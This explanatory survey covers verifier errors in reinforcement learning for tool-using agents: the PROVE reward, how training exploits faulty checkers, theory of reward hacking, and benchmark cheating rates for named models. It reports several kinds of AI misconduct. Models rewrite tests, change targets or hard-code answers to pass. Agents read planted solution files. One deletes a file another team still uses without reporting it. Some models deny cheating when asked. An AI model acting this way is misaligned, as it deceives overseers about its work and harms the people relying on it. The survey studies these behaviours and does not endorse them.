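| Efficiency | 0.15 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool names | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Argument values | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0.83 |
| **Total** | | **1.30** | **1.24** | **0 to 0.80** | **1.28** |

Run D, which sends the money to the wrong place, scores higher than run B, which refunds the card. Run D loses 0.017 for the wrong refund method, and run B loses 0.06 for making four calls over the budget. Run B would score higher only if the weight on argument values exceeded 0.36. Abdelaziz and colleagues chose 0.1 because they saw no similar gains at much higher or lower weights.

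Three of run C's terms are zero divided by zero because the agent made no calls and so has no matched pairs. Setting these terms to 0 gives the run a total of 0. Setting them to 1, because the agent made no bad calls, gives it 0.8. Run C comes last either way, but the choice could matter early in training. Under the second convention, an agent whose only call names the right tool but omits a required parameter would score 0.47, less than the 0.8 for making no calls.

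If run C scores 0, the GRPO advantages are +0.62 for A, +0.51 for B, −1.73 for C and +0.59 for D. Once the agent no longer produces runs like C, a group of A, B and D has advantages of +1.01, −1.36 and +0.35, so the update discourages B's correct refund and reinforces D's wrong one. With GDPO's separate normalization, D's advantage would be slightly negative but still above B's. Training can correct the mistake in a group that contains only runs like A and D, because GRPO scales even a gap of 0.017 up to full-size advantages. This works only while the runs hardly differ in anything else, since a single call above the budget lowers the reward by 0.015, nearly as much as the wrong refund does.

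### Other ways to do the same task

Some variations on the refund show how far the reward can depart from the result:

| Run | Correct result? | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds the card, then refunds the order again as store credit | no | 1.30 |
| D: refunds as store credit | no | 1.28 |
| Refunds the card after one extra lookup with a tool outside the reference | yes | 1.25 |
| B: refunds the card after six repeated lookups | yes | 1.24 |
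| Omits a parameter, repeats the call correctly and refunds the card | yes | 1.22 |
| Refunds the card without looking up the customer | yes | 1.13 |
| Looks up the customer and stops | no | 0.97 |

The first row assumes that the payment server accepts the second refund. If it does, that refund doesn't lower the reward, because the budget has slack. The sixth row assumes that the order lookup doesn't depend on the customer lookup. The last run earns three quarters of the maximum reward for one harmless call, because validity, tool names and argument values are averaged over only the calls the agent made, so stopping early lowers only coverage.

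None of the five terms is based on the order's state after the run, although a program could check it on a live server. Xu and colleagues combine call matching, a comparison of the final database, and a length penalty. In their experiments, weighting the first two equally worked better than using either alone.

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference calls. Its reward checks the format, the tool definitions, whether every call runs, and the final answer, which is worth half of the total. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues chose this large share because, with a smaller one, the model learned to write valid calls that ran but didn't produce the right answer. On tasks with chains of five or six calls, an 8B model was right 90% of the time when trained with this reward and 0% when trained with the *ToolRL* reward.

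Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the second figure to the reference path, which penalizes other valid solutions. But their own reward, which has no reference path, also scored 0% on these tasks when they removed its execution check. *ToolRL* may therefore have failed largely because it lacks the feedback that PROVE gets from running the calls.

### Results for four models

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained each model for 350 updates with groups of 16 runs. They also trained each one to imitate the teacher's conversations, using the same data. The table gives each model's score before training, after imitation and after PROVE:

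| Model | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 / 26.2 / 29.0 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 28.6 | 76.7 / 74.7 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 22.4 / 26.9 | 25.8 / 11.5 / 29.3 | 78.8 / 76.3 / 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 / 22.5 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 15.2 / 21.8 | 66.9 / 72.2 / 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 / 29.0 / 33.5 | 24.9 / 19.6 / 31.3 | 73.5 / 75.2 / 77.9 |

BFCL Multi-Turn tests longer conversations with tools, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. PROVE improved every score and beat imitation in 11 of 12 comparisons. Imitation made three of the four models worse at customer service on τ²-bench, so the reward seems to add something beyond the teacher's examples.

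The gains on BFCL Multi-Turn range from 0.1 to 10.2 points. The benchmark has 800 tasks (Liu and Han, 2026, *Asking Earns Nothing*), so after training Granite solved one more task, Qwen3-8B seven more and Qwen3-4B 82 more. Training Qwen3-8B was unstable at the learning rate used for Qwen3-4B, so the researchers used a rate 20 times lower. At that rate, all five terms of Qwen3-8B's reward stayed almost flat, which makes it doubtful that its gains come from learning what the reward measures.

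Qwen3-4B's largest gain, 15 points, was on tasks where a tool is missing at first and the agent should ask or explain. Liu and Han found that the benchmark doesn't score the turn on which the agent should do this, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned to ask. A prompt instruction to act without asking raised GPT-5.4's score by 16.0 points when a tool was missing and by 13.5 when a detail was missing, without any training.

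The benchmark can't show whether the agents became more efficient either. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) explains that the benchmark checks the final state and whether the reference results appear among the agent's results, so extra calls carry no penalty. The benchmark would pass a run like B and fail a run like D, whereas PROVE's reward ranks D above B. During training, though, the efficiency penalty shrank towards zero for three of the four models.

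Comparisons with other papers are unreliable. Xu and colleagues measured 41.3% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks for an untrained Qwen3-8B, far above the 26.9% that PROVE's version reached after training. The official verdicts also contain errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench, and disagreed with 18.5% of the verdicts. Such errors affect scores before and after training, so they cast more doubt on a gain of one point than on a gain of ten.

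### Removing one term at a time

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B without each term in turn, and once with no slack in the budget:

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
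| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| No slack (β = 0) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

A budget without slack did worse than no efficiency penalty on the first two benchmarks. This fits the researchers' argument that agents sometimes need extra calls to gather information. Removing the argument-value term, the only one that separates run A from run D, caused the largest drop on τ²-bench.

Another of their experiments makes these differences hard to interpret. When they regenerated the training data with a different teacher, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They describe the results as within noise, yet only one change to the reward lowered that score by more. If 6.4 points can be noise, the BFCL scores can't be used to tell which terms matter. If the drop is real, much of the model's gain depends on which teacher wrote the reference calls. With the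 second teacher, Qwen3-4B still scored 3.8 points higher than before training.

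## How training exploits a verifier's errors

How much a verifier's errors affect training often depends less on how common they are than on whether the agent can learn to trigger them, as it can with the store credit in run D.

### Random errors shrink the learning signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the run is right or wrong. Let $f_+$ be the false positive rate and $f_-$ the false negative rate. A wrong run then earns $f_+$ on average and a right run earns $1-f_-$. With an error-free verifier the difference between them is 1, but with random errors it becomes

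$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. If a share $p$ of the runs is right, the mean is $f_+ + Jp$ on average, and the expected differences from it are

$$\text{right: } (1-f_-) - (f_+ + Jp) = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } f_+ - (f_+ + Jp) = -Jp.$$

Without errors, these differences from the mean would be $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. Suppose a refund checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong runs and rejects 10% of right ones. If runs A and B are right and C and D are wrong, A and B each earn 0.9 on average, C and D each earn 0.2, and the mean is 0.55. The differences are ±0.35 instead of ±0.5, or 70% as large.

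Gupta and Joshi note that this formula is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The division makes false positives more harmful than false negatives when the agent rarely succeeds. With a success rate of 5%, large groups and $J = 0.7$, a correct run keeps 83% of the advantage it would have with an error-free verifier if all the errors are false negatives. If they are all false positives, it keeps only 32%, because the many wrongly accepted runs increase the standard deviation.

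In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in an idealized model that wrong answers disappear during training if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J = 0$, the rewards contain no information about correctness. They found the same boundary at $J = 0$ in experiments on programming tasks. In theory, a positive $J$ below 1 mainly slows learning, but slower learning can also lead to a worse result when training has a fixed length. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$, the models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

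Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting $J$ of 0.4.

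*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of false positives and false negatives on programming tasks. With a single random seed, the peak average test reward was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%. A model trained with 15% false positives and 5% false negatives reached 0.906, higher than the model with both rates at 5%, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

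The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by at most two points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because flipping every reward in a group of eight correct runs leaves the rewards equal and produces no update, whereas flipping just one gives that correct run an advantage of −2.65.

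### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a separate copy of each model with each faulty checker. The table gives accuracy on new sums after 500 updates:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
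| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

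The "python" checker left both models far worse than before training. They learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, instead of just adding the word to their usual solutions. At the start of training, an ordinary attempt earned the reward about one time in five, while a response containing "python" always earned it. The updates therefore favoured invented outputs over real calculation.

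The word "Certainly" did less damage because the models put it in front of mostly correct working. Their accuracy still stopped improving early, because any response containing the word earned the full reward, whether or not the sum was right. Accepting near misses had a similar effect. Within about 50 updates, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave, so in most groups every response earned the same reward and the group provided no training signal.

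To measure how harmful a trigger is, Egashira and colleagues take the set $S_t$ of responses that contain trigger $t$ and average the advantages $A^*$ those responses would get from an error-free verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

They call this the conditional advantage. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. The researchers then trained 51 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

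| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt, which contains those words. A rarer harmful phrase had little effect because the model learned to solve the sums before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases that often appear in correct solutions spread along with those solutions, and accuracy then levelled off. In the refund group, store credit appears in one run of four and has a conditional advantage of −1, so the status check's trigger is both common and harmful.

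The verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict these effects. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate. The "python" error had no effect on a model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word. How reliably an error triggers the reward also matters. When "python" triggered it only half of the time, the models didn't learn to exploit the error. A wrong answer with the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a model that learned to do the sums could earn about 0.9.

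Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if a checker rejects every right answer to a certain kind of question, a model can't avoid the error and learns nothing from those questions.

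### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues describe this process mathematically for a verifier that accepts every right response and some wrong ones. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a right response and $p_H$ the probability that it gives an accepted wrong one, which they call a hack. Training maximizes the total acceptance rate $p = p_G + p_H$. The hacked share is $q = p_H/p$, so $p_G = p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change,

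$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted responses. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger. When the refund agent moved from a mixture of A and C to a mixture of A and D, the hacked share rose from 0 to 0.5, which lowered correctness by more than the higher acceptance rate raised it.

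Two forces change the hacked share:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

Here $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions of parameter change that make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely, respectively. Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common.

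Leakage is positive when learning to favour right responses over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to right responses. For example, an agent might learn to call `issue_refund` instead of just sending a message, but usually enter store credit as the refund method. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

In the simplest case, the policy has one possible response of each kind, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. In a neural network, the responses share parameters and the threshold can differ. In one of the paper's simulations, correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell from the start when it was 0.5.

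Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Before GRPO, the researchers had trained the model on examples of which 30% copied the hint, so this experiment shows a learned hack becoming more common rather than a model discovering one.

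The theory assumes a fixed verifier, fixed tasks and continuous updates that follow the exact gradient, without sampling noise or GRPO's clipping. The growth condition applies only to the current policy and can change during training. The theory also assumes no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer, because the policy may stop giving those responses.

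### What the training record can't reveal

Suppose two shops train the same agent on the same requests with the same status check. One shop wants refunds to go back to the customer's card, and the other accepts store credit equally. If the training code makes the same random choices for both, it produces identical runs, rewards and updates, because nothing in training depends on what the shop wants. A monitor that reads only the training record must therefore reach the same verdict for both shops, so it either misses the hacks at the first or raises a false alarm at the second.

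Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove three limits on what anyone can do with the verifier's feedback alone:

- No monitor can reliably detect whether the policy is producing hacks.
- Even if hacks are known to exist, no monitor can guarantee the right verdict on any particular accepted response.
- No change to the updates can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing right responses, because a right response under one designer's wishes may be a hack under another's.

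The third limit also applies to the common penalty for drifting from the original model. Some monitors may still work in practice. For example, a person who reads that the customer asked for a card refund can rule out store credit by using knowledge of the task that the verifier's rewards don't supply. Checking some accepted runs by other means adds the same kind of information.

### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact true reward

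*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward a program can compute. A set of permission rules allows or blocks a tool call according to ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and earlier violations. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all. The model receives the rules, one combination and the decision, and writes a short explanation.

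The true reward measures whether the explanation cites the features that caused the decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the decision regardless of the other features' values, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to such a reason, and recall is the share of the reason's features that the explanation cites. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose the shop's rules blocked a refund only because the agent hadn't identified the customer. An explanation that also cited the amount and the refund method would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, for a harmonic mean of 0.5.

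The researchers built seven degraded verifiers and audited them without the model they planned to train. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones that cite every feature, and compared the scores each verifier gave them. The selection error is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. They also recorded whether each verifier was optimistic, meaning that its scores were above the true reward on average.

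They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier, while the exact program also scored every explanation. Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731 on rules it hadn't seen. Where the table lists two results for one setting, they come from two random seeds:

| Verifier | What it scores | Selection error | True reward after training | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
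| Exact | Precision and recall | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Control |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features fix the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall only | Share of a reason that is cited | 0.193 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome only | Whether the stated decision is right | 0.453 | 0.714 | Starved |
| Noise, 5% | Citations, each flipped with 5% probability | 0.080 | 0.821 | Diluted |
| Noise, 15% | The same with 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
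| Noise, 30% | The same with 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Coarse categories | Groups of features instead of single ones | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | Harmless |
| Outdated policy | Citations under rules with one missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Model judge | Citations as a language model reads them | 0.090 | 0.865 | Harmless |

The model learned to exploit the sufficiency verifier by padding its explanations with extra features. Citing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the verifier doesn't penalize padding. In the first of the two training runs, the verifier's reward on unseen rules ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 with the verifier but 0.55 with the exact program. The explanations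 became slightly shorter, so a check on their length would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only verifier gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. The prompt already contains the decision, so almost every explanation stated it correctly and received the same reward.

Random errors in reading the citations diluted the training signal but didn't give the model a shortcut to learn. At an error rate of 15% per feature, about 80% of explanations contained at least one such error. The damage also depended on the training method. With an earlier setup that didn't limit the size of updates, the true reward at this error rate collapsed to 0.083.

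The last three verifiers' errors were harmless. These verifiers often gave explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them correctly, and GRPO mostly uses the ranking. The outdated policy scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, yet the trained models did about as well as the control models.

For these runs, the loss of true reward compared with the control was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

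where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a learning signal. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for the others. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relation after the runs had finished, and it predicted only about half of the damage from the outcome-only verifier. The values of $s$ in the table come from a second audit, also done after training, although the first audit had given similar values for the sufficiency (0.208) and outcome-only (0.504) verifiers.

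### What failed to replicate

The researchers rewrote the training code for different software and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, adding a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The four patterns appeared again in the two configurations that tested every verifier. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons with a control, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

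The damage was smaller in the replication, at 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The slopes fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio between the slopes could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. None of the explanations tested, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, accounted for the smaller damage. With a second random seed, the outcome-only verifier did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier (0.094 and 0.093), so a starved model can also drift far from the true goal.

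The researchers also used real permission rules from 14 public policies, but most decisions depended on only one or two features. This made the task so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no verifier did measurable damage. When the researchers tested the padding model on five of these policies without further training, it had the highest overall score of six models because its recall of 0.965 made up for its low precision.

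The models in the study had at most about 4 billion parameters, and several verifiers had only one training run in the original experiment. The models explained decisions instead of carrying out tasks, so the results don't show how well such an audit would predict hacking in an agent that acts over many steps.

### Does training create hacking or amplify it?

An update can reinforce only what the policy produces, so a hack must appear in at least one run before training can make it more common. Some researchers think RLVR then increases hacks relative to correct responses. Others think it only removes rejected responses, and that the trained model inherits its hacks from the original model.

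The first view has a simple theory behind it. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, the odds between two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same request, with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\cdot e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

If the verifier accepts both responses, their rewards are equal and the last factor is 1, so training doesn't change their relative odds. If the original agent produces run A three times as often as run D, the trained agent does too.

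*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this view with programming tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of false positives didn't grow during training in any of the three settings, and a run twice as long gave the same result. Nearly half of the extra reward from the weak tests went to programs with real bugs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20.

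In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found strong amplification. Their task asks the model for a formula that uses each of the given numbers once to reach a target. The model returns both its solution file and the test file, so it can rewrite the test. Of eight models trained directly with RLVR, two learned to cheat and six improved at the real task. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target 57, one of the two changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

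The researchers then fine-tuned the other six models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The models hardly ever cheated after this fine-tuning, but during RLVR cheating rose to 80–90% of responses in two of them, and one reached 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning that model, cheating stayed near zero throughout RLVR. A small share of cheating examples was therefore enough for RLVR to make cheating common in some models, though Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

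The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The model that reached 96% almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done, while the one that changed its target had seen no examples. Some of the first model's tendency to cheat carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model judged that the first model had cheated in 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training. In these solutions, the first model typically hard-coded the answers to the visible tests instead of rewriting the test code.

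Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose an explanation for the conflicting results. A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task also changes its behaviour on others. If a verifier accepts store credit on every refund task, each of those tasks pushes the agent towards store credit. If the verifier accepts it on only one order, the tasks that reject it push the agent away. As a first approximation, the hack spreads when

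$$u > \bar V,$$

where $u$ is the share of tasks that accept it and $\bar V$ is the policy's current acceptance rate. A more exact version gives more weight to tasks on which the model is likely to produce the hack. Because $\bar V$ rises as the model improves, training can amplify a hack at first and suppress it later.

In one experiment, a tiny model learned 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. The average share of the model's answers that exploited these errors started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16% when all 64 had the same one, although the 16% result varied widely between training runs. With updates three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points when the error was shared and still fell by 10 points when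 the errors were different. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer affected this share.

The number of errors a designer fixes is therefore a poor guide to how much the fixes help. In another experiment, the verifier had both kinds of error, and the researchers removed either the shared wrong answer or an equal number of separate ones. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate at the standard update size and 38 points more accurate at the larger one.

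This could explain why cheating spread in *Countdown-Code*, where rewriting the test works on every problem, but did not spread with the weak programming tests, whose errors differ from task to task. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. Their model had about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, and they planted the errors themselves. They have not measured $u$ in either of the earlier experiments.

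## Reward hacking observed in AI agents

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. The points were a proxy for racing well.

Today's agents take comparable shortcuts in programming, data analysis and security tasks, and several groups now measure how often.

### Rates for the newest models

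On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated far less than most others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

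| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
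| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Their lead over Grok 4.7 is much too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A verifier that measured only free space would have accepted this run.

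The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it pays for the public evaluations itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Another test found higher rates of cheating for the same two Anthropic models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating in about 10% of Claude Fable 5.2's runs and about 30% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work with a benchmark still in development. Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss. Its descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms.

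### Planted shortcuts in terminal tasks

People and models often disagree about whether a run counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a shortcut in each task. Each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench has an added folder that contains the reference solution and the grader's tests, as if left there by accident. Monitoring software logs every access to these files.

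Five agents attempted every task under five conditions, which differed only in one added instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
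| The same, mentioning a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues regard the second row, a general warning not to cheat, as the most realistic, because a designer usually doesn't know which shortcuts exist. The warning cut the rate roughly in half for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. In one run, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution was an exploit and concluded that it was valid problem-solving. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the files was still allowed.

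The first row is harder to interpret. The paper describes a readme file in the folder as indicating that agents should stay out, but the readme text printed in the paper only explains what the files are for. Without a warning, an agent might reasonably treat the files as material for the task. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That run is logged the same way as one in which the agent doesn't disclose reading the tests.

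Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the software logs only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others. But the software also logs accidental access, which Gemini reported in one run, so the rates are lower bounds only if every access counts as a hack.

Agents accessed the files more often on tasks that models take longer to solve. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so many of these agents weren't using the files as a last resort.

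### Why tests give such different rates

Roth and colleagues ran all five models except Gemini on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description so that no honest solution can pass, the four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. In the other benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents solve programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The four models did so at most 2% of the time, perhaps because they could solve the problems honestly.

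Of these four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most with the planted files and least on ImpossibleBench, so how often a model takes one kind of shortcut is weak evidence of how often it takes another.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests agents on tasks that take several tool calls and contain shortcuts that could arise naturally. An agent might skip a verification step, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or alter a function that affects its evaluation. Across 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. Gupta and Joshi give a range of 0% to 22.3% across 13 models, apparently for the same benchmark. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone, cheated substantially more than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning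 encourages hacking, although V3 also had training that R1-Zero lacked.

AI agents also seem prone to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the five leading models it tested had all cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Reward hacking rates also depend on how many tasks can be hacked. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured this by telling three strong models to look for ways to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them. The models couldn't see the verifier's code, but they found hacks for 409 tasks (22%). At least that share of the tasks can therefore be hacked, but the figure doesn't measure how often the models would hack without being told to.

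The amount of reward hacking found also depends on the method of detection. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR first looked for hacking by OpenAI's o3 among runs with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found some, and discovered far more, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026) instead compares two scores for each agent. It plants a shortcut in the public part of a dataset but not in the held-out part, so a large gap between an agent's scores on the two parts suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

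Nobody has comparable rates for everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a language model labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The collectors haven't verified the reports. The reports also don't show how many runs went well, so the 6% can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat.

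### What developers disclose

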